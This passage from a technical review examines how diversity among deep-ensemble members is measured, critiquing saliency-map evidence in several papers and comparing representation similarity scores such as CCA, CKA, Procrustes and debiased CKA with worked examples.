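It also displays five randomly selected channels from several layers. For these, the average perceptual-hash distance is 31.2 in the snapshot pair and 34.8 in the pruned pair, more than eight times the gap for the whole final layer. The larger gap may be partly due to the different layers, but it may also be partly due to chance, since five channels are a small sample.

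The members' predictions also differ by similar amounts in the two kinds of ensemble. *Neural Subnetwork Ensembles* (Whitaker, 2023) reports disagreement rates on CIFAR-10 of 0.034 for a snapshot ensemble and 0.036 for a pruned one, though with a different type of network.

Whitaker and Whitley also made SmoothGrad maps for 50,000 photographs and illustrate the results with a picture of a puppy and a kitten. Both snapshots focus on the puppy, while one pruned member focuses on the puppy and the other on the kitten. The pruned members differ as one would hope in a diverse ensemble, but a single picture cannot show how common this is.

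### Sub-networks that share one encoder

*Diversified Ensemble of Independent Sub-Networks for Robust Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Vahidi, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) relies more heavily on a Grad-CAM figure for its argument. Its method first trains a network without labels. The version based on SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give similar outputs for the two copies and different outputs for other images. One large network, the encoder, processes each image, and several small sub-networks each turn the encoder's output into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method computes the usual training loss from the average embedding and an additional diversity loss from the spread between the embeddings.

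If $\sigma_o$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $o$ across the sub-networks, and $\sigma'_o$ is the same quantity for the other copy of the image, the diversity loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{div}} = \sum_o \Bigl[\max(0,\, \alpha - \sigma_o) + \max(0,\, \alpha - \sigma'_o)\Bigr]$$

With $\alpha = 0.15$, a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.05 adds 0.10 to the loss, and one with 0.2 adds nothing. This penalty stops the embeddings from becoming identical, but it doesn't guarantee that they encode different features. Suppose two sub-networks compute the same embedding, but one adds 0.15 to every coordinate and the other subtracts 0.15. The standard deviation is then about 0.21 and the penalty is zero, although the two embeddings carry the same information.

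Vahidi and colleagues compared ten sub-networks with a deep ensemble of ten separately trained networks. They measured disagreement on CIFAR-10, divided by the error rate as Fort and colleagues recommend, and found the two ensembles on par. They also showed Grad-CAM maps from the encoder's last convolutional layer and concluded that the sub-networks have more feature diversity than the deep ensemble. They gave no similarity score for the maps. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains how they chose the images or which score they used for Grad-CAM. The choice isn't obvious, because an embedding consists of many numbers that don't stand for classes.

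These two findings could both be true, since members can use different features and still disagree equally often. But the maps are poor evidence for the claim about features, because all the sub-networks share one encoder. For a given image, the encoder's last layer has the same channels for every sub-network, so standard Grad-CAM on that layer can differ between sub-networks only in the weights $\alpha_k$ it gives those channels.

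In the earlier example with two channels, suppose one sub-network gives weights of 1 and 0 to the ear and grass channels, and another gives them 0 and 1. The first map shows only the ears and the second only the grass, so their cosine similarity is 0. The sub-networks rely on different parts of the image, which is one sense of feature diversity. But the encoder has learned only one set of features, and both sub-networks receive all of it.

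Now suppose one of two separately trained networks has a channel that detects the outline of an ear, and the other has a channel that detects the fur on it. Both channels respond in the top left cell, so with weights of 1 both maps are (4, 0, 0, 0) and their cosine similarity is 1. The maps make the sub-networks look as diverse as possible and the separate networks look not diverse at all, even though only the separate networks have learned different features. Real sub-networks are more complicated than a pair of fixed weights, and their Grad-CAM weights change from image to image, but the sub-networks still share channels.

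The paper's method with ten sub-networks was much better calibrated than an ordinary network or a ten-member deep ensemble, though the deep ensemble was the most accurate on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 0.039 for the ordinary network, 0.029 for the deep ensemble and 0.016 for the method, with accuracies of 92.8%, 94.2% and 93.6%. On CIFAR-100, the ECE values were 0.086, 0.119 and 0.048, in the same order. The method took 3.8 hours to train, compared with 36 hours for ten separate networks.

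However, according to the paper's description of this test, Vahidi and colleagues freeze the encoder, remove the sub-networks, and train a single linear layer on the encoder's output. This classifier makes one prediction per image, so the improvement has to come from how training with the sub-networks changed the encoder, not from averaging their predictions or using their disagreement. The sub-networks' diversity may have helped cause that change, but that would be an effect on training, which the arithmetic of averaging does not describe.

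An experiment in the appendix makes this less clear. Using the sub-networks only during the first, label-free stage lowered ECE from 0.039 to 0.032. Using several of them only during the later fine-tuning stage lowered it to 0.021, and using them in both stages lowered it to 0.023. If the main results come from an encoder whose sub-networks have been removed, their ECE should be close to 0.032. Yet it is 0.021 even with three sub-networks, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the fine-tuned sub-networks stay in place at test time, averaging could account for some of the gain in the fine-tuning part of the appendix experiment.

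It is also unclear how much the diversity loss itself contributes. Vahidi and colleagues credit it with the lower ECE, but they base this on a comparison with ordinary SimCLR, which lacks both the diversity loss and the extra sub-networks.

### Training members to have different maps

In *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023) measured how similar the members' activation maps were and then tried to make them less similar. They first took ordinary deep ensembles on each of four image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200) and compared the cosine similarity of the members' Grad-CAM maps with the number of members that agreed with the ensemble's prediction. When the maps were more similar, more members usually agreed with the prediction.

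This is better evidence than a handful of pictures, although the paper shows the relationship only as a plot, without a correlation coefficient. The plot doesn't establish that different maps cause different predictions, because a blurred or cluttered photograph could lead to both. If each map shows what supported the class that member predicted, members that disagree will tend to have different maps for that reason alone.

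Their training method, Saliency-Diversified Deep Ensembles (SDDE), tests the causal claim more directly. It trains $N$ members together and adds the average similarity of their maps to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i>j}\cos(S_i, S_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta_i)$$

Here $S_i$ is member $i$'s Grad-CAM map for the correct class, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is cross-entropy (the training equivalent of NLL), and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dereka and colleagues used five members, with $\lambda = 0.1$ for MNIST and 0.005 for the other datasets.

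The penalty made the members' maps less similar than those in a plain deep ensemble or in ensembles trained with three other diversity penalties, which act on predictions or hidden activations. This was also true on OOD images. However, the members' predictions became hardly any more diverse. On a correlation measure where lower values mean more diversity, SDDE and the plain ensemble scored 59.3 and 58.9 on CIFAR-10, 61.4 and 62.9 on CIFAR-100, and 93.8 and 93.7 on the full ImageNet dataset. The differences on the two CIFAR datasets are smaller than the variation between training runs. Since making the maps clearly more different barely affected predictive diversity, the relationship in Dereka and colleagues' first experiment does not seem to be mainly causal.

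Accuracy also changed little. It was 96.08% for SDDE and 96.07% for the plain ensemble on CIFAR-10, 81.33% and 80.95% on CIFAR-100, and 75.20% and 75.16% on ImageNet. After every ensemble's confidence was adjusted on validation data, calibration improved on CIFAR-100, where ECE fell from 0.038 to 0.035 and NLL from 0.721 to 0.693. ECE was practically the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and rose slightly on MNIST. For artificially corrupted images, ECE fell from 0.047 to 0.040 on CIFAR-100 but rose from 0.047 to 0.048 on CIFAR-10.

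The largest reported gains were in OOD detection. In the main comparison, though, SDDE also computed its uncertainty score differently, averaging the members' scores before the softmax while the other ensembles averaged probabilities. Dereka and colleagues later used score averaging for every ensemble. The table shows SDDE's lead over the plain ensemble in both comparisons, in AUROC points on a 0–100 scale. Both "near" and "far" OOD images show classes that are not in the training data, but only the near ones resemble the training images.

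| Dataset | Near, different scoring | Near, same scoring | Far, different scoring | Far, same scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.11 | 2.79 | 1.54 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 1.05 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 1.78 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.05 | 3.26 | 0.18 |

When both kinds of ensemble use the same scoring, SDDE loses most of its lead everywhere except on near-OOD images for MNIST. The change in scoring, which doesn't depend on diverse maps, therefore accounts for most of the improvement on the other datasets. SDDE's advantage was also small or absent when Dereka and colleagues trained both kinds of ensemble with some OOD images.

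### Diverse gradients as a defence against attacks

The theoretical case for diversifying gradient maps is stronger when the aim is to resist adversarial attacks, in which someone slightly changes an image's pixels so that a network misclassifies it. Attacks on one member often fool the others, which limits the protection an ensemble offers.

An attacker uses the gradient to decide how to change the pixels. If members 1 and 2 have gradients $s_1$ and $s_2$, a small step $\delta$ in the direction $-s_1$ lowers member 1's score for the correct class and changes member 2's score by approximately $s_2 \cdot \delta$. When the two gradients are perpendicular, this product is zero, so the attack on member 1 has almost no effect on member 2. This argument depends only on the gradients, so it holds even if the map doesn't reveal which features a member uses.

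Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth (2022), in *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries*, therefore penalised the cosine similarity between gradient maps:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SMD}}(x) = \log \sum_{m}\sum_{l>m} \exp\bigl(\cos(s_m, s_l)\bigr)$$

Each ensemble had three members, and the attacker knew all their weights. In the strongest setting, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3. On MNIST, a repeated-step attack called PGD reduced the ordinary ensemble's accuracy to 2.9% and the diversified ensemble's to 21.4%. Combining the penalty with another defence raised the diversified ensemble's accuracy to 54.7%. Accuracy on unaltered digits stayed at about 99%.

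The 21.4% is an average over five training runs with a standard deviation of 14 points, so the benefit was unreliable. On CIFAR-10, the same attack reduced the ordinary ensemble to 1.0% accuracy and the diversified one to 2.3%, both below the 10% expected from random guessing. None of the defences that Bogun and colleagues tested did much better on this dataset. The argument about gradients holds only for small steps, and an attacker who knows all the weights can also target the whole ensemble at once.

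### When maps mislead

A map shows where a member responds in an image, and different features can share a location. A cat's outline and its fur occupy much the same pixels, so a network that relies on shape and one that relies on texture can produce nearly identical maps. Conversely, two members that both detect wheels may produce different maps, one brightest on the front wheel and the other on the back wheel.

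Some methods also produce plausible maps that have little to do with what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. One replaces a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the map changes. The other compares maps from a normal network with maps from a network trained on shuffled labels, which can memorise its training images but can only guess on new ones.

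Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed almost the same even when the weights were random, so these methods would make the members of any ensemble look alike. For two other methods, the result depended on the measure. Their maps still looked like the original object, and correlations that ignored the sign of each pixel stayed high, but correlations that included the sign fell to about zero. By one measure, the structural similarity index, even Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little as those of the guided methods.

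A network's architecture affects its activation maps even before training. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) cites an untrained convolutional network whose features were good enough to classify handwritten digits with 2% error. Members of a deep ensemble share an architecture, so their maps are likely to be somewhat similar even if they learn different things.

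Later work has repeated the tests with mixed results. *FedXCrop* (2026) studied a network that identifies plant diseases. Randomising only the final classifier gave a correlation of 0.39 between the old and new Grad-CAM maps, but 0.75 for SmoothGrad. The SmoothGrad maps changed substantially only after the randomisation reached earlier layers. Adebayo and colleagues had found that SmoothGrad responds clearly to shuffled labels, so its reliability may depend on the network and the test. This is a concern for Whitaker and Whitley's puppy and kitten maps, which were made with SmoothGrad. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also stresses that visual impressions and numerical measures can support opposite conclusions about the same maps.

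Differences between maps can be misleading too. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradient saliency to select features from biological data on corals. When only the random seed changed, the selected features overlapped no more than randomly chosen ones would. An ensemble of these networks would look very diverse, but mainly because its members started from different random weights.

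*Agree to Disagree* (2021) argues that such instability is real feature diversity. It found that explanations differed between networks trained with different seeds, data orders or dropout rates. This happened with both gradient methods and methods that alter the input, so a quirk of one method is less likely to be the cause. But *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that the explanation method can matter more than the network. SHAP assigns credit to each input and makes some random choices in doing so. The study varied the network's seed and SHAP's seed separately. The network's seed generally caused more disagreement on two smaller tabular datasets, while SHAP's seed caused more on two larger ones.

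### What a quantitative comparison would need

Recent ensemble papers still rarely measure differences between members' maps. *Exploring Synergistic Ensemble Learning* (2025) compares Grad-CAM maps from different architectures by eye and acknowledges that they can be inconclusive. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Laksara and Thayasivam, 2025) averages the maps of nine members into one, which removes the differences. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) shows maps from a single member and states that they don't explain the ensemble.

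*AtomEx* (2026) offers a better example, although it studies simplified copies of one image classifier rather than an ensemble. It trained three copies from different seeds and tested whether they divided images into the same groups of pixels. It fixed its measures before looking at the results and used all 120 test images that the original classifier had labelled as a beagle or a school bus. For beagles, 73% of the pixels that two copies both used lay in matching groups. The figure was 29% when the second copy's groups came from a different image, a baseline needed to judge whether 73% is high. The paper points out that the measure leaves out pixels that only one copy used, which are the ones the copies disagreed about most.

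A similar design could test Vahidi and colleagues' claim. It would compare maps for every pair among the ten sub-networks and every pair among the ten separate networks, using all the CIFAR-10 test images and one stated target score. It would report each pair's map similarity alongside two baselines, the similarity for unrelated images and the similarity between a trained and a randomised network. Repeating the training with several seeds would show how much the result varies by chance.

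For the sub-networks, the comparison should separately report how much the Grad-CAM weights differ, since the channels cannot differ. The experimenters could also cover the region of an image that is bright in one member's map but dark in another's. If the members rely on different regions, the first member's score should fall much more than the second's.

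## How is the similarity of two internal representations measured?

Activation maps can miss differences between features in the same part of an image. Representation similarity scores compare the activations themselves. To calculate one, a researcher runs the same $N$ inputs through two ensemble members and records the activations of one layer from each as matrices $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The rows must be in the same order in both matrices, but the columns need not correspond, and the two layers can have different numbers of neurons.

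A small example is enough to compare the main scores. Suppose three features take these values on inputs 1 to 4:

$$a=(1,1,-1,-1),\qquad b=(1,-1,1,-1),\qquad c=(1,-1,-1,1)$$

Each feature splits the inputs into two pairs in a different way, and no two features are correlated. Member 1 has one neuron for $a$ and one for $b$, while member 2 has one for $a$ and one for $c$. They share one of their two features, so 0.5 would be a natural similarity score.

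### Why not compare neurons one by one?

The order of neurons in a network is arbitrary, so same-numbered neurons in separately trained networks have no special relation. Pairing each neuron with the most strongly correlated neuron in the other member fails when members spread the same features over several neurons. For example, a member 3 might have two neurons that hold $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. Adding and subtracting them recovers $a$ and $b$, so member 3 encodes the same features as member 1, but no neuron in one member has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other.

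Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) show in *SVCCA* that this happens in trained networks. They trained two small networks on the same toy task from different random starts. The most active neurons in the two networks looked unrelated, but certain weighted sums of neurons were almost identical. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, 25 well-chosen weighted sums gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 neurons of a layer, while 100 individual neurons could not match the first 20 sums. Raghu and colleagues therefore treat a neuron as the list of its activations on all $N$ inputs, and a layer as the space of all patterns that weighted sums of its neurons can produce, which is the same space for members 1 and 3.

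### Which changes should leave the score the same?

A similarity score should give members 1 and 3 the maximum, so it has to be unaffected by some changes to the activations. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues defines the main ones:

- Reordering the neurons swaps columns of $X$.
- An orthogonal transformation replaces $X$ with $XQ$, where $Q^\top Q = I$. It can rotate, reflect or reorder, but it keeps all distances and angles between inputs. Members 1 and 3 differ in this way.
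- Isotropic scaling multiplies all activations by the same positive number.
- Translation adds a constant to each neuron's activations. Most scores deal with this by first subtracting each neuron's mean.
- An invertible linear map replaces $X$ with $XA$ for any invertible matrix $A$. It can also stretch some directions more than others.

Researchers disagree mainly about the last of these. Raghu and colleagues favour scores that don't change under invertible linear maps, because the next layer can undo such a map by including $A^{-1}$ in its weights, leaving the network's output unchanged.

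*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) gives two reasons against using a similarity score that ignores invertible linear maps. First, such a score ignores the strength of each direction, which carries information. Gradient descent learns strong directions first, and networks from different random starts develop similar strong directions. Second, the paper proves that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and its activations have full rank, the score is the same for every such layer. This is a practical problem because some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images.

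In the four-input example, suppose member 1 gains a very weak third neuron with activations $0.001c$, and member 2 gains one with activations $0.001b$. Weighted sums of either member's neurons can then produce every mean-zero pattern on the four inputs, so the two members are identical under any score that ignores strength.

### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of neurons in the two members that correlate as strongly as possible. After finding the best pair, it looks for the next best pair that is uncorrelated with those already found:

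$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\, Yv_i), \qquad \bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

Here $p$ is the number of neurons in the smaller layer. For members 1 and 2, the best pair is $a$ with $a$, which has a correlation of 1. The remaining pair, $b$ in one member and $c$ in the other, has a correlation of 0, so the mean is 0.5.

CCA gives a direction that is mostly noise the same weight as an important one. Raghu and colleagues' singular vector CCA (SVCCA) applies CCA only to each layer's strongest directions, keeping just enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. This cut-off can make the score jump. If both members encoded $a$ ten times as strongly as their other feature, $a$ alone would explain 99.01% of the variance, SVCCA would discard $b$ and $c$, and the score would rise from 0.5 to 1. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*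 (2025) keeps the top ten directions instead, so SVCCA scores in two papers can be different quantities.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps all directions but takes a weighted mean of the correlations instead of a plain one. Each correlation $\rho_i$ gets a weight $\alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$, where $h_i$ is the canonical direction, scaled to length 1, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. Directions that contribute more to the neurons' activations get larger weights.

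### Centered kernel alignment

CKA starts with a table for each member that records how similar each pair of inputs is, so it doesn't need to match neurons or directions between members. In the linear version, the entry for inputs $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of their activations, so the table is $K = XX^\top$ for one member and $L = YY^\top$ for the other. The row for input 1 is $(2, 0, 0, -2)$ for member 1, where its opposite is input 4, and $(2, 0, -2, 0)$ for member 2, where its opposite is input 3.

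Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each written out as one long list. If each neuron's activations have mean zero, this equals

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example, the numerator is 16 and the denominator 32, so CKA is 0.5, the same as the mean canonical correlation.

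Kernel CKA fills the tables with another measure of similarity between inputs. The most common alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$k(x_i,x_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}$$

The matrix $H = I - \frac1N \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ centres the tables. A small $\sigma$ makes the score depend mostly on which inputs are very close together. Researchers usually set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs.

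Kornblith and colleagues tested these scores on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random initialization. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another network was the one at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 1.4% to 15.1% with the CCA variants, and 80.6% to 99.3% with RBF CKA, depending on $\sigma$. This result made CKA the standard choice, although all the scores did reasonably well on Transformers. The test checks only whether a score can rank layers by similarity. Studying an ensemble requires measuring how different two members are at the same layer, and a score can rank layers well while missing most of that difference.

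### Procrustes, nearest neighbours and topology

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\sqrt{\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}$$

The last term contains the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) first scales each matrix to norm 1, then converts the distance to a similarity of $(2-d)/2$. Members 1 and 2 have a distance of 1, so their similarity is 0.5. Because $d$ cannot exceed $\sqrt2$ after the scaling, completely unrelated representations still score 0.29 rather than 0. If $Q$ can only reorder neurons, the measure becomes Permutation Procrustes, which *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures,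 also defines. This measure would treat members 1 and 3 as different.

Nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity looks only at which inputs are close together. For each input $i$, it finds the $k$ nearest other inputs in each representation, $\mathcal N_i^k(X)$ and $\mathcal N_i^k(Y)$, and calculates their overlap:

$$J(X,Y)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\frac{|\mathcal N_i^k(X)\cap\mathcal N_i^k(Y)|}{|\mathcal N_i^k(X)\cup\mathcal N_i^k(Y)|}$$

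With $k=2$, input 1's neighbours are inputs 2 and 3 in member 1, and inputs 2 and 4 in member 2. The two sets contain three distinct inputs and share one. The same holds for the other three inputs, so the score is 1/3. This is the lowest possible score when there are only three other inputs to compare with. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich use $k=10$ on large test sets.

Representation topology divergence compares how inputs group together at different distances. In each representation, it links all inputs that are closer than some distance $r$ and slowly increases $r$. As $r$ grows, clusters form and merge, and loops appear and fill in. If two clusters merge at a smaller $r$ in one representation than in the other, this is a discrepancy, and it counts for more the wider the range of $r$ over which it lasts. The divergence adds up all discrepancies, so 0 means no difference. It has no upper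 limit, so a single value is hard to interpret, but values can still be compared with each other.

The table shows which changes leave each score the same.

| Measure | Reordering | Rotation | Isotropic scaling | Invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | if it keeps the same directions |
| PWCCA | yes | no | yes | no |
| CKA (linear) | yes | yes | yes | no |
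| Procrustes (norm 1) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Jaccard | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Topology divergence | yes | yes | yes | no |

### Model stitching

All these scores describe the geometry of the activations, whereas model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. The experimenter joins the early layers of member 1 to the late layers of member 2 with a small new layer, and trains only that layer on the original task. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as member 2, then member 1's representation contains the information member 2's late layers need, in a form the new layer can convert.

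In the four-input example, a linear stitching layer can pass on $a$ but cannot build $c$ from $a$ and $b$. The combined network works if member 2's late layers rely only on $a$ and fails if they need $c$. Stitching therefore has an advantage over geometric scores, because it ignores differences that don't matter for the task. But $c$ is the product of $a$ and $b$ on every input, so a stitching layer that can multiply would compute $c$, and the test would not detect the difference. The result thus depends on how powerful the stitching layer is. It can also depend on the direction of stitching, since member 1 may contain everything that member 2 needs but not the reverse. Each pair of members also requires its own training run.

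### A strong shared feature can hide a weaker difference

Now suppose both members encode $a$ three times as strongly, while $b$ and $c$ stay the same. The row for input 1 becomes $(10, 8, -8, -10)$ in member 1's table and $(10, 8, -10, -8)$ in member 2's. The two tables are almost the same, and CKA rises from 0.5 to 0.988, although the members still share only one of their two features.

The reason is visible when CKA is written in terms of each representation's principal components, the uncorrelated directions that together account for all its variance:

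$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the components of the two members, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ are proportional to the variance that each explains. CCA uses the same overlaps $\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2$ without the weights. Tripling $a$ multiplies its variance by 9 in each member, and CKA multiplies the two variances together, so $a$ now counts 81 times as much as $b$ or $c$. The other scores fall in between:

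| Measure | Equal strength | $a$ three times as strong | Weight of $a$ relative to $b$ or $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| PWCCA | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.50 | 0.78 | 9 |
| Linear CKA | 0.50 | 0.988 | 81 |

Jaccard similarity with $k=2$ stays at 1/3. With $k=1$, it is 1 after the change, because every input's nearest neighbour is the other input with the same value of $a$.

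*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether similarity scores in real networks react to changes that matter, such as deleting important directions. Procrustes again outperformed CKA, doing consistently well while CKA and CCA often did poorly. The paper suggests that CKA is insensitive to moderate differences because it depends on squared variances.

Trained networks seem to share mainly their strongest directions. Kornblith and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks trained from different random starts and found that their tables of input similarities agreed only on the strongest directions. In the 64-neuron layer just before the classifier, about ten directions matched, which is also the number of classes. Any accurate ensemble member has to separate the classes by that point, whichever cues it uses. A high CKA in a late layer may therefore mostly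 reflect that both members are accurate.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared networks trained on inputs whose features they controlled. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 contained an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 contained a hard one that depends on whether two of the values differ (XOR). They trained some networks on labels that the easy feature predicted perfectly, and others to output both features. The networks trained to output both had representations very similar to those of the networks that relied on the easy feature, even though they also encoded the hard one. Hermann and Lampinen measured similarity mainly with representational similarity analysis, which correlates two tables of dissimilarities between inputs, and CKA gave a similar pattern.

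In an ensemble, the easy feature could be background colour, for example. If every member encodes it strongly, the members will look similar even if they differ in subtler features that determine their predictions on difficult cases.

Hermann and Lampinen's experiments with images also show that a low similarity score does not necessarily mean that two networks rely on different properties of the image. Two networks trained to recognise shapes had a similarity of 0.624. Two trained to recognise textures had a similarity of only 0.408, lower than the 0.619 for two untrained networks, even though they had learned the same task. Hermann and Lampinen use XOR to explain how this can happen. One network can compute it by combining an "and" neuron with an "or" neuron, and another by using a separate neuron for each valid combination, yet the correlation between their tables is negative.

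CKA can also be low when two members encode the same features at different strengths. If one member encodes $a$ three times as strongly as $b$, and another encodes $b$ three times as strongly as $a$, their CKA is only 0.22. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) derives the formula $2M/(M^2+1)$ for a constructed pair, which gives this value for $M=9$ and approaches 0 as $M$ grows. It proposes a version of CKA that weights each group of equivalent neurons equally, regardless of their number or strength. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong, irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can also lower CKA, to about $\sqrt{k/N}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions in the original representation and $N$ is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is 0.03.

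### A few unusual inputs can decide the score

A single input with very large activations can dominate the table of similarities. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, calculated what happens when one of two identical representations changes at a single input $\hat x$, whose activations move further and further away. Linear CKA approaches

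$$\frac{1}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

where the middle fraction compares the squared length of that input's original activations with the average, and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions. For 10,000 inputs, a typical $\hat x$ and $D=25$, the limit is 0.0005, even though 9,999 of the inputs have the same activations in both.

The same theorem covers moving a whole group of inputs. Davari and colleagues took the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and shifted the activations of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA with the original fell to near 0, but one linear classifier could still classify both versions with over 90% accuracy. They also retrained a network to produce chosen CKA values between its layers. They could make the values high between all layers or low between all layers,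 while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. Training an ensemble to have low CKA could in principle lower it in the same way, with little effect on what the networks can classify.

These shifts were artificial, but dominant inputs also occur naturally. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) studied large networks in which many consecutive layers had a CKA near 1 with each other. A small number of images caused this. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that was trained from a different random start. Removing the 10% most dominant images eliminated the high similarity between layers in all three networks examined, and in one network removing 1% was enough. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) had earlier found that removing the first principal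 component nearly eliminated it.

Dominant images can raise or lower the similarity score between two members. If both members react strongly to blue backgrounds, CKA will be high whatever else they compute. CKA will be low if one reacts to blue and the other to white, which is a real difference in features but may be a poor guide to how the members treat the other 90% of images. Recalculating the score without the dominant images shows how much they affect it. Switching to an RBF or cosine kernel is not enough, since Nguyen and colleagues found that all the kernels they tried were sensitive to dominant images.

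### Too few inputs inflate CKA

With many neurons and few inputs, standard CKA is high even for unrelated random data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation from earlier work. For two random matrices with $P$ neurons each, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

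Two unrelated representations with 512 neurons score about 0.84 when compared on 100 inputs, but only about 0.05 on 10,000. The inflation from using few inputs is usually smaller in real networks, because their activations are correlated and so behave like data with fewer neurons.

This bias comes from the diagonal of each table, where every input is compared with itself. These entries are always positive, and with many neurons they outweigh the rest. Debiased CKA uses an estimator that leaves them out. In Murphy and colleagues' tests, it stayed near 0 for random matrices of any width. They also compared image networks with brain recordings. When they shuffled the recordings so that these no longer matched the images, debiased CKA fell to zero but standard CKA barely changed.

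Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1, and negative values mean less similarity than expected by chance. In the original four-input example it is −0.5, because one shared feature is the smallest possible overlap: on four inputs, two members with two features each must share at least one direction. When both members encode $a$ three times as strongly, debiased CKA is 0.98. The correction therefore removes the bias from having few inputs, but strong features still dominate the score.

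The number of inputs also affects how stable the score is. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared networks on subsets of ImageNet with between 1 and 40 images for each of its 1,000 classes. Scores from most versions of CKA became stable at about 10 images per class, or 10,000 in total. Versions using an RBF kernel with a small $\sigma$ needed more.

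### Similarity that is already in the data

Two photographs with similar pixels often produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, trained or not. Two networks' tables of activation similarities can therefore agree because both resemble the table of pixel similarities. Davari and colleagues found high CKA in the early layers among a normally trained network, one trained on random labels, and an untrained one, although their filters looked completely different.

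Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, propose a correction. They calculate the table $K_0$ for the raw inputs and subtract the multiple of it that best fits each member's table:

$$\tilde K = K-\hat\alpha K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K_0,K\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle}$$

They then remove any negative eigenvalues and apply CKA to what remains. In one demonstration, CKA between the first layers of two networks whose weights they had randomised by adding noise was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and its fine-tuned copy. After the correction, the randomised pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, the expected order. The demonstration used only 20 images, so the bias from few inputs may have contributed to the original scores.

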